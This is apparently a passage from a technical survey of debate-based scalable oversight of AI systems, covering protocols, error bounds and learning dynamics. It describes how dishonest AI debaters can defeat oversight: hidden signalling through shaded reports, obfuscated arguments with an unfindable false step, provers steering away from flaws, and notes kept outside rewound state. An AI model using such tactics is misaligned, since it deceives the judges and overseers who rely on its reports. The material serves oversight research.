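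The protocol thus turns a limit on report error at each step into a limit on error per question, and K determines how tight the per-step limit must be. However, debaters can still vary their reports within the tolerance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shade its reports to convey information about something unrelated to the question while barely affecting its chance of winning. For example, a defender could lean slightly towards "safe" on every line by one contributor. The verdict on the patch would still be correct, but the judge would think too highly of that contributor.

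Each report conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the critic also look for deviations that persist across a window of rounds, which are easier to detect than one small deviation. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they studied.

### Repeating the debate

An error of 40 percent would be useless if it were final, but the evaluator can hold the debate many times with fresh randomness and take the majority verdict. If each debate is right with probability p, the majority of n debates is wrong with probability at most

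exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

With p at 2/3, this falls below 1 percent after 83 debates. The bound is cautious, since the actual error after 83 debates is below 0.1 percent and 47 would be enough for 1 percent. For other targets, the bound gives these numbers:

| Target error | Debates if each is right 2/3 of the time | Debates if each is right 3/5 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 346 |
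| One in a million | 249 | 691 |

Repeating the debate makes the error as small as the evaluator likes, as virtual implementation requires. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 42 more debates in the middle column, whereas it took ten times as many steps in the 400-step mechanism with small fines. The result holds even if the dishonest debater adapts from one debate to the next, because the truthful strategy has the same minimum chance of winning each debate whatever the opponent does.

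The method requires that the protocol be right more than half the time on the question at hand. A protocol that is always right on two thirds of questions and always wrong on the rest has the same average error after 83 debates as after one. Repetition also can't correct a mistake that most people make. If 70 percent of engineers would call a disguised back door safe, about 70 percent of a larger sample will still call it safe.

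Training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues worried about how debaters would behave near one. We can at least calculate the effect on the verdict from the incentive slack, which is the most either debater could still raise its chance of winning by changing strategy. With a slack of 5 percentage points, a guarantee of 60 percent falls to 55, and the number of debates needed for a 1 percent error rises from 231 to 922. If the slack reaches 10 points, the guarantee falls to 50 percent, and repeating the debate can't improve it.

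### How much must the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the question and the debate together. It again assumes judgments without noise and debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose a circuit of a million gates, each performing one simple logical operation, can compute the answer. The defender writes down the value of every gate. The critic names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads the name, the gate's value and its two inputs, 23 bits in all, and checks one operation.

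If any bit of a million-bit question might change the answer, the judge can't read many fewer than 20 bits, because it must be able to reach every bit of the question. Each bit it reads gives it two options for where to look next, so reading 20 bits lets it reach only about a million positions. Allowing errors hardly helps, since a randomised judge that may be wrong a third of the time still has to read about 17 bits.

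A million-bit question needs at least around 20 bits, and harder questions can take more, although the paper concludes that around 20 are enough however hard the question is. If the smallest circuit that can check a debate has a trillion gates, this method takes 43 bits. For any question that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the number of bits grows only logarithmically. The noisy protocol takes 20 million answers by comparison, which suggests that most of its human effort goes into measuring a disputed probability precisely, and very little into finding the right place to look. The paper leaves open how many bits debaters with limited computing power would need, and what happens when human judgments are part of the question.

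### Questioning one system from a saved state

All these debates depend on a second system that is willing to object. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-system protocols for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work by rewinding an AI system, which an evaluator can't do to a person. The evaluator saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another question. The system has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

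Suppose a computation relies on a large number of human judgments. The system computes every answer it claims people would give, along with the steps that lead from those answers to the result. It stores this record in an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which any two valid records differ in many places. The judge can test whether the claimed answers lead to the claimed result by rewinding the system and asking for a few symbols at a time. The judge then picks some answers at random and asks people whether those answers are right.

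These random checks are enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. To support a false result, the system must therefore falsify more than that fraction. If ε is 5 percent, 22 random checks find a false answer at least two thirds of the time, and 90 checks find one at least 99 percent of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many judgments the computation uses.

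In the theorem, a truthful system always passes, and a false result passes with probability at most 1/3. The evaluator can therefore repeat the protocol and reject the result if any run fails. This reduces the error faster than repetition does in the noisy debate, and after five runs a false result passes with probability at most about 0.4 percent.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that use a small image classifier in place of a person. The classifier predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The largest computation used about 67 million of these predictions, but the judge needed a median of about 76 checks to reach an error of about one in a trillion. The system did roughly 60 times as much work as the computation required.

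The guarantee doesn't depend on rewards or equilibria, so it also covers a system whose goal is to get the flawed patch accepted. But it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. The guarantee also treats each human judgment as a fixed answer, which avoids the noise that made disputes in the earlier protocol so resource-intensive.

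Requiring robustness excludes close decisions. If 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, up to 16 of those 66 could turn out to be wrong without changing the majority. If only 50 support it, a single error reverses the majority. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its debate rules. The critic wins if it can show that a few small errors would make the defender's argument fail.

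If the defender claims that 66 of 99 papers support it when most don't, a critic that picks one of those 66 claims at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. The debate may then have to examine that claim in the same way, and after three such levels the critic's chance of reaching a false claim is still at least 1 in 64. A truthful defender never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie, and 293 debates would expose a lying defender with 99 percent probability. Checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims, because each of the three levels multiplies the number by 99.

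### Designing the winning rule

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how an evaluator should pick a winner when both debaters can present only true evidence. In its example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. An economist argues for each side, and the politician has time to check four examples from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has the 32.

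The politician can learn more by giving some examples more weight than others, even for an irrelevant reason such as the number of letters in a country's name. An economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have one that gets more weight. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's constructions, the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible submissions, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked one wins. Each economist's best strategy is to submit their highest-ranked option, whatever they know about the other's evidence.

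If one economist has 32 examples and the other has 8, and each submits a single example, the economist with 8 has the highest-ranked one 20 percent of the time. If each submits a set of four instead, the politician checks only eight examples, and the economist with 8 wins about 0.2 percent of the time. The chance is so much smaller because 32 examples make 35,960 sets of four, while 8 make 70.

With this kind of rule, the error shrinks in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule can improve on that rate in general if the debaters don't know each other's evidence. If they do know each other's evidence, the evaluator can highlight a random selection of submissions, so the weaker side probably has only a few. Highlighted submissions beat all others, and random draws made in advance decide which of two highlighted submissions wins. The stronger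 side can then usually find a submission that beats everything its opponent has, and the error falls faster than any fixed power of the ratio.

An error-free rule may exist in a particular case, but deciding whether one does is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. An evaluator may therefore have to settle for an approximate rule even when an exact one exists. All these rules pick the side with more evidence, which is not always the right side. The defender of a flawed patch might show a thousand tests that it passes, while the critic has only one input that crashes it.

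The 0.2 percent in the minimum-wage example is an average error. Once the politician has published a ranking, the economists' best submissions are fixed, so the rule is certain to pick the right side in most possible situations and the wrong side in the rest. Someone who knew the ranking in advance could look for a question on which it fails. The evaluator can make 0.2 percent a limit on the error for each question by drawing a new ranking for each debate, after the question and the evidence are settled but before the debaters choose what to submit.

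## How small can the error be when debaters have limited computing power?

In the halving debate about prime numbers, a critic that can't count the primes has to guess which half contains the lie. For numbers a thousand binary digits long, the critic has almost no chance of guessing right a thousand times in a row. The defender can't count the primes either, but it only has to split a false total into two plausible parts.

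In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano showed that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. They ran debates between people on physics problems, with judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest side could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which reaches a false conclusion through so many steps, with so few errors, that neither debater can find an error even though both know there is one.

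### An error that nobody can find

Suppose a defender wants to argue that a flawed patch is sound. It picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, the patch is sound". Because the patch is flawed, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A critic that can't tell whether A is true knows that the defender has made a false claim but not which one.

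The defender can support each claim in a similar way. For A, it picks a new statement B and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Each level doubles the number of steps without adding an error. After 20 levels the argument has about a million steps, one of which is false. The critic would have to settle a new even-odds question at every level to find it.

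A judge would probably notice if A was unrelated to the patch. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for ordinary-language arguments therefore uses relevant sub-claims that are probably true if the conclusion is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they were studying, including questions about icebergs and a train on a circular track.

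The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Some honest arguments in these debates had around 30 steps before they were half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final step to side with the honest debater on it. In both kinds of debate, one side points to a long argument in which nearly every checked step holds up, and the other insists there must be an error somewhere.

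Sometimes the honest debater can explain why its failure to find a flaw in an argument proves little. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is false without finding the factors, but it can tell the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, but they worry about cases where an expert distrusts an argument because of an intuition built on many examples, which a layperson has no way to check.

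An ideal debate reaches the right verdict because a truthful critic has a winning reply to every lie. With limited computing power, the critic may be unable to find that reply. If it has to guess which half contains the false step at each of 20 halvings, it finds the step in about one in a million debates, so the defender of a flawed patch nearly always wins. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the wrong verdict even more likely.

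Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, an evaluator can trust only conclusions in the class MA. For these, one system could write out a complete argument of manageable length and a judge with access to random numbers could check it, so there is little reason to hold a debate. Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit and requires the defender to write out the whole argument. To go beyond this limit, an evaluator needs arguments that reach a wrong conclusion only if they contain many errors, because a critic can find one of many errors by chance.

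### Probabilities in place of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the critic an *estimator*, which estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the error. The defender, or *prover*, chooses which sub-claim to examine next and gains only if it can say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

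Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. This implies that the main claim is false and gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a sub-claim and calls 90 percent too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero because it has no more information than the estimator about which sub-claim is false.

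The protocol has d levels, q sub-claims at each level, and a number ρ that the evaluator sets in advance. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The protocol draws a "true" or "false" with that probability, and the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
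3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether it makes the claim true (1) or false (0). The prover gains or loses the difference between this result and the earlier estimate, depending on whether it named the right direction. The stake is 1/ρ^k when k levels remain.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim in place of the claim.
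5. After the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The prover gains or loses the difference between that judgment and the estimate, now at full stake.

A truthful prover can't win if the estimator can hide a big lie among many small ones. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For example, if a conclusion requires all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10. Making one randomly chosen sub-claim false gives each sub-claim only a 0.1 probability of error, but makes the conclusion certainly false.

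Suppose a patch is sound, and the argument for it has ρ = 4 and a single level. An honest estimator would say the patch is certainly sound, and the prover would earn 1/16, or about 0.06. If the estimator says 20 percent instead, the prover's expected first reward falls to about 0.01. But the estimates for the sub-claims must also imply 20 percent, or the prover will profit from the inconsistency. Because the argument is stable, an error of 0.8 in the conclusion requires an error of at least 0.2 in some sub-claim. The prover picks that sub-claim, a person confirms that it is true, and the prover earns 0.2. The prover's total is then about 0.21, so the estimator loses more than three times as much as it would by being honest.

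An earlier preprint defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's present authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

### What the average guarantee requires

The theorem for dishonest provers compares the prover's reward with its accuracy. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

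(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the evaluator likes if the estimator does enough work. A truthful prover with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per question, so lying lowers its average reward.

From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, in equilibrium, the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. Of this, 2ε allows for questions on which even a truthful prover may fail, ε for imperfections in the estimator, and 2ε for the incentive slack of the two debaters.

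With ρ at 4, three levels and ε at 1 percent, the error is below 5 percent, but the conditions are strict. The prover must be able to answer every sub-claim on all but about 1 question in 25,600, its arguments must be stable equally often, and the incentive slack must stay below 0.00004. These numbers are small because a truthful prover can count on only 1/256 per question but may lose about 1 on a single question it can't defend.

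The bound concerns average error because the estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't gain from them on average over the whole distribution of questions. They may be far off for a particular flawed patch. In the example with ten sub-claims, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten, and on those occasions its reward doesn't show that its conclusion was false.

The equilibrium is also a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and chooses a best reply. Here the prover commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator by repeatedly running the prover against itself, so each dishonest prover needs its own estimator, and one that refutes a prover's current lies may fail against later ones. They recommend giving the estimator several training updates for each update to the prover.

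The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find the estimator. It describes a training procedure that nobody can carry out, because each step requires the true answers to the hard sub-claims. The procedure serves only to show that a suitable estimator exists and isn't too large. But the bound on its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99.

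### True claims that the protocol rejects

If an argument isn't stable, a truthful prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish an honest argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, at least on average, so stability affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe it is.

This could still exclude much of what an evaluator wants to know. A patch is sound only if every part of it is safe, so the obvious argument for its soundness is as sensitive as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead supply tests with such broad coverage that no single one is essential. That may persuade an estimator that the patch has no ordinary bugs, but a patch with a back door that opens for one secret input would pass all the tests. They also propose using Lean proofs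 for claims that depend on every step and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the original version to other researchers and left open how often people can find enough independent evidence. In the discussion that followed, Barnes praised the formal work but said that it doesn't solve the examples she had used to introduce the problem. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising honest arguments, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

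In the same discussion, Irving added the condition that the two debaters must be the same model or similar ones, so that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it. In the example with ten sub-claims, a prover that knew which one was false could safely call 90 percent too low for any of the others and gain 0.1 every time.

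*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows where such a theorem would fit in a developer's argument that a system is safe. Training by debate would limit the system's error rate, and continued training would keep that rate from rising during use. The developer would then have to show that the system can't cause unacceptable harm at that rate, so the sketch covers only settings that can tolerate some mistakes.

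### A critic that picks at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in their July revision that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues present a protocol that handles the same class of problems but limits the error on each question. Their critic picks the next sub-claim itself, at random, with odds that depend only on the structure of the argument, and doesn't try to work out where the lie is.

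Suppose the defender has given an answer to each of q sub-claims, and everyone has agreed on a rule that turns these answers into a verdict on the main claim. A set S of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in S, and no others, would reverse the verdict. The *fractional block sensitivity* ρ is the largest possible value of

The total weight of the blocks is Σ w_S, where every w_S ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

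This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. Dividing the weights by ρ gives a strategy for lying, in which the defender picks a block S with probability w_S/ρ and lies about exactly the sub-claims in it. The verdict is then always wrong, but each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. So the larger ρ is, the less often the defender needs to lie about any one sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

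Every linear program has a second version, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual tells the critic where to look. It gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i ≥ 0 and minimises

Σ t_i, where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The critic picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ. Since every sensitive block has total weight at least 1, the critic picks a member of any given block with probability at least 1/ρ.

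In the earlier example, the defender claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the rule is a majority vote. A majority needs 50 papers, so if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. The best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers and zero for the rest, which gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.88. The critic's chance of finding a lie is therefore at least 17/66, slightly more than a quarter. Li and colleagues round ρ up to 4, its value when exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers support the conclusion.

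In the full protocol, the evaluator sets a limit for ρ. At each level, the defender breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers them. The defender loses at once if the answers don't support the claim or if the critic shows that ρ exceeds the limit. Otherwise, the critic draws a sub-claim at random, and the defender must support its answer in the same way. At the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

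The proof tracks a false claim down the tree. If the defender's claim is false, some of its answers must be false, and correcting them would reverse the verdict. These answers therefore form a sensitive block, and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the defender is again supporting a false claim, one level lower. After d levels, the person judges a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d).

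With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is the 1 in 64 chance described earlier. If the evaluator rejects the claim after a single loss, 293 debates, each ending with one human judgment, bring the chance of missing a lie just below 1 percent. Every additional 146 or so debates cut the remaining error tenfold, so the evaluator can make it arbitrarily small on every question, as virtual implementation requires.

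Most of the saving comes from the size of the majority. The table assumes three levels with the same majority at each, and uses exact values of ρ:

| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | Fewest false claims behind a false conclusion | ρ | Debates for a 99% chance of exposing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

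When a conclusion rests on 50 of 99 papers, the critic can do no better than check them one by one. If the limit is 4, the defender of such a conclusion loses immediately, even if all 50 claims are true. A truthful defender with 65 papers also loses immediately, because 65/16 is slightly more than 4.

### What the critic no longer has to know

Obfuscation doesn't help the defender against this critic, because the critic doesn't rely on finding the error. The critic also doesn't need to be as capable as the defender. Its honest strategy is a calculation and a random draw, so an ordinary program could carry it out, at least when the linear program is feasible to solve. Using such a program as the critic would also remove the danger that two AI systems share an interest in the wrong verdict.

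But an obfuscated argument of the original kind remains hard to check. If a claim holds only when both of its sub-claims are true, ρ is 2. With 20 levels, the chance of exposing a lie in one debate is again only about one in a million. The evaluator would need about 4.8 million debates for 99 percent confidence, so it would take less work to check each of the roughly one million final steps. The protocol saves work only when ρ is well below the number of sub-claims.

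Li and colleagues say that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters. This is slightly stronger than what they prove, at least as economists use the term, because a critic that knew which sub-claim was false would do better to pick it than to draw at random. Their theorems show that each debater has one truthful strategy with a guaranteed result, whatever the other does. In the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator has no such strategy and must adapt to each prover. A fixed strategy should be easier to reach in training, as Li and colleagues also argue.

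The incentive to be truthful in a single debate is still weak. A defender of a false claim wins up to 63 times in 64, so if training rewards each debate separately, lying may lower its win rate by less than 2 percentage points. The evaluator can correct this by rewarding the defender only if it wins every debate in the series.

A series of 293 debates also requires very consistent judges. Li and colleagues treat human judgment as a fixed answer to each question, which a truthful defender can predict. If the judge randomly departed from its usual answer 1 time in 100, a truthful defender would win all 293 debates only about 5 percent of the time. The evaluator would have to count losses instead of rejecting the claim after the first loss, and would need roughly 1,500 debates to tell a liar from a truthful defender with 99 percent confidence. The protocol also requires that people can confirm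 each breakdown is valid, for example that a majority of these 99 papers would settle the question.

Single-system protocols for robust computations use a similar idea. Li and colleagues point out that if a result stays the same under any change to a fraction ε of the human answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. A result that tolerates errors in 5 percent of the answers therefore has a ρ of at most about 20. The linear program can do better when some answers matter more than others, because it assigns more of the checks to those answers.

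### Why ρ^d is a limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They combine the judge and an honest critic into a single checker, show it the complete tree of sub-claims, and let it talk to the defender as much as it likes. If every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε must look up at least

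(1 − 2ε)·ρ^d

human judgments. With 66 of 99 papers at each of three levels and an error of 1 percent, that makes at least 58 judgments, compared with 268 for the protocol. With 50 of 99, it is 122,500.

To see why, suppose the claim is true and the checker makes m look-ups in all. Given how often it looks up each final question, the linear program guarantees a set of final questions whose answers, if changed, would make the claim false. The checker looks up at least one question in this set with probability at most m/ρ^d. Now suppose there is a second world where only the human judgments on those questions differ. The claim is false there, but a dishonest defender can behave just as the truthful one did in the first world. Unless the checker looks up one of the changed judgments, it sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same verdict.

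The count includes judgments that the critic looks up itself, so the bound limits how far the critic and the judge can reduce their combined work, not just the number of questions a person has to answer. If the critic looked up all the judgments first, it could show the judge a single false step, as in doubly-efficient debate.

The argument assumes that the final questions are all different, since one answer would settle the debate if they were all the same. It also treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that the checker can learn what people would say about a question only by asking it. The second world is possible only because the judgments that differ there have no connection to the ones that stay the same.

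A better protocol would have to give up the black box or some other part of this setting. A single untrusted system can convince a judge of any true statement in PSPACE, but the method works on the code of the computation, and nobody can read the code of human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that the judge needs only one query to the outside source if that source is a polynomial of low degree and the system can't break the cryptography involved. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small share of points, so a false answer at one point can be detected at almost any other. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a person's opinion of a patch.

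An evaluator could replace the person with a model trained to imitate one, since the model, unlike a person, has code. The guarantee would then cover the model's verdicts, and the evaluator would need separate evidence that people agree with those verdicts.

Li and colleagues also suggest exploiting the defender's limits. Their lower bound allows the defender unlimited knowledge, but a debater making an obfuscated argument doesn't know where its error is. Barnes hopes for a protocol that checks whether the debaters would recognise a faulty branch. A mathematician can recognise a faulty lemma in a proof that a primality test works, but not a false claim that a 617-digit number has no factor below X. Neither of the new protocols uses that difference.

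## Do real AI systems behave as the theory predicts?

Most of the theorems so far describe agents that have already found their best strategies. An AI system finds its strategy in training, by trying actions and doing more of those that earn a reward, and it may never try the message that would expose a false consensus. Economists have found that the outcome of such learning depends on a quantity called regret.

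### Learning from regret

*Regret* is how much better an agent would have done with some other message. Suppose a reviewer has played the same game 100 times and averaged 0.6 points. If it had reported "flawed" every time, and the others had acted the same, it would have averaged 0.7, so its regret for "flawed" is 0.1. In *regret matching*, the agent next chooses each message with a probability proportional to that message's positive regret, so a message with a regret of 0.1 is twice as likely as one with 0.05. The agent doesn't have to know what the others want or what an equilibrium is.

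Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that when all agents learn by a rule of this kind, their record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal may assign each agent a message, and no agent gains by sending a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but a game can have many others. A mechanism with only good Nash equilibria may therefore still lead learning agents to a bad outcome.

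Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) close this gap in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*. They prove that, under the same assumptions as the exact mechanism of Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, Maskin monotonicity is also necessary and sufficient for implementation in correlated equilibrium.

Their mechanism handles challenges in much the same way, except that an agent can also challenge itself. Each agent lists everyone's preferences, including its own, and separately makes a claim about the state, which may conflict with its list. An agent pays a fine of 2η if another agent challenges its claim, where η is larger than anything at stake in the outcome. It pays η if its claim contradicts its own preferences as the others have listed them. Another fine, which can be arbitrarily small, keeps the others' lists accurate when this matters.

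Suppose an agent's claim would lead to the wrong outcome. By monotonicity, some agent's true preferences must challenge it. If another agent's preferences do, the claimant is fined 2η. It does better by telling the truth, because it then loses less than η through the outcome and at most η in other fines. If only the claimant's own preferences challenge the claim, the others' lists reveal this, and the claimant can save η by correcting its claim. The argument holds even if the agents use a shared signal to coordinate their messages.

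Banerjee and colleagues also simulated a trade between a buyer, who values a good at 12 or 20, and a seller, who can produce it for 2 or 8. The designer wants a price of 6 if the value and the cost are both low, and 10 otherwise. In the simulation, the true value is 12 and the true cost is 8. If both agents claim that the cost is 2, the seller gets 6 and loses 2. The seller can challenge the claim by selling half the quantity for 3, which cuts the loss to 1. If the cost really were 2, the same challenge would reduce the seller's profit from 4 to 2.

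Regret-matching agents settled on the truth after about 200 rounds. With the mechanism of Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, they typically took 2,500 rounds or more. With a virtual version of that mechanism, which always runs its lotteries with a small probability, they took about 5,000. These results are for one state, and the paper shows a sample run of each mechanism without reporting how much the runs varied.

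The example fails in another state. Suppose the value is 12 and the true cost is 2, but both agents claim the cost is 8, so the price is 10 instead of 6. The buyer's preferences are the same whether the cost is 2 or 8, so it has no challenge to make. To challenge the claim, the seller would need an alternative worth at most 2 to it if the cost is 8 and more than 8 if the cost is 2. But lowering the cost by 6 adds at most 6 to the value of selling one unit. The designer's aim is therefore not Maskin monotonic, and no mechanism can rule out this false claim, however the agents learn.

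### What "on average" leaves open

Regret is incentive slack measured after the event, as how much more an agent could have gained by sending different messages, given what the others actually sent. Banerjee and colleagues compare an agent's record with always sending the same message. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem uses a finer comparison, in which the agent replaces one message with another only on the occasions when it sent the first.

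For example, suppose an agent sends A in half of the rounds and B in the other half, and earns 0.5 each time. Sending C would have earned 0.6 in the rounds with A and nothing in the rounds with B. Always sending C would have averaged only 0.3, so the agent has no regret by the simpler measure. But it could have earned 0.1 more in each round with A by sending C instead. Agents can therefore eliminate the simpler kind of regret without reaching a correlated equilibrium, even if the mechanism is proven to have only one.

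The convergence also concerns the share of rounds with each outcome, so it limits average error, in the terms used for debates. If 1 percent of outcomes are wrong after 10,000 rounds, the evaluator has made 100 wrong decisions, and the theorem can't be used to identify which ones. In the theorem, every round repeats the same game in the same state, but a reviewer sees a different patch each time, so it has to learn what to report about sound patches and about flawed ones.

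Small incentives make learning slow. In the 400-step patch mechanism, a false first report may lower a reviewer's payoff by only about 0.00013, after allowing for the fines it might avoid. To guarantee that fewer than 1 percent of its first reports are false, the reviewer must reduce its average regret, the amount it could have gained per round by correcting those reports, to about 0.0000013. The usual learning rules guarantee only that average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Leaving constant factors aside, reaching that level would take more than 500 billion rounds. The two-round version, in which a reviewer's first report doesn't affect its own fine, needs about 900 million.

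These are worst-case figures, and the trade simulation suggests that learning can be much faster. But regret matching also keeps a running score for every message, and a reviewer in the 400-step mechanism has 2^401 possible messages, compared with a few dozen for each trader.

### Learning what the judge will accept

To calculate its regret in a debate, a system would have to know how the judge would have ruled on arguments that nobody made. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that lack this knowledge. Earlier theorems on debate assumed that the debaters know the judge's rule, but these debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might follow. They get one verdict per question and never learn the right answers.

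On each question, a proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge decides whether the arguments support the answer. Lechner and colleagues call a round *irrefutable* if the proposer gives the right answer with arguments that win whatever the responder says. The proposer's regret is the number of rounds it loses. The responder's regret is also its number of losses, but excludes irrefutable rounds because it can't avoid losing them.

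They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Every wrong answer can be refuted, so in a round with a wrong answer, either the proposer loses or the responder loses when it could have won. Suppose the proposer loses 30 of 1,000 rounds and the responder loses the other 970, of which 950 were irrefutable. The regrets are 30 and 20, so at most 50 answers were wrong. An evaluator can't easily apply the bound, because counting the irrefutable rounds requires knowing how the judge would have responded to every possible reply.

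Winning debates is a poor substitute for this measure. In one of their examples, the debaters argue about the same question repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One compels the judge to reach the right verdict, while the other leaves the judge believing whatever the responder says. If the responder wants to minimise its worst-case losses, every response is equally good, including agreeing with the proposer, because in the worst case the proposer always has the compelling argument.

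There is then a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The responder agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and the proposer has no reason to change it. The expected share of wrong answers is therefore at least a quarter, even though the proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average. If the responder minimises its regret instead, it always contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play. So a proposer that almost never loses may be truthful, or its opponent may not be challenging it.

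Lechner and colleagues also consider debaters that cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. Their *debate learning dimension*, d, is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic strategy for such debaters can be forced to make. In their example, opponents that minimise regret are wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The example seems weaker than they suggest, because every question but one has the same right answer under all the possible rules, so the debaters already know those answers. A proposer that wants to avoid losing would give the right answer to these questions, since any other answer always loses to a competent responder.

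The results on mistaken judges are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, a learner sees the right answer after each attempt. If a small share of those answers are wrong, the learner's error rate can approach that share. In a debate, the verdict shows only how the judge reacted to one exchange of arguments. For every d, there are cases where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, even for the best learner. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

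If d is 5 and the judge is wrong once in 1,000 verdicts, this limits the debaters' mistakes to 8 percent of questions. If the judge is wrong once in 100, the limit rises to 80 percent, which is too high to be useful. Noise in human judgment made the debate protocols resource-intensive even for debaters that knew how people would answer. Debaters that have to learn this from the verdicts are even more sensitive to noise.

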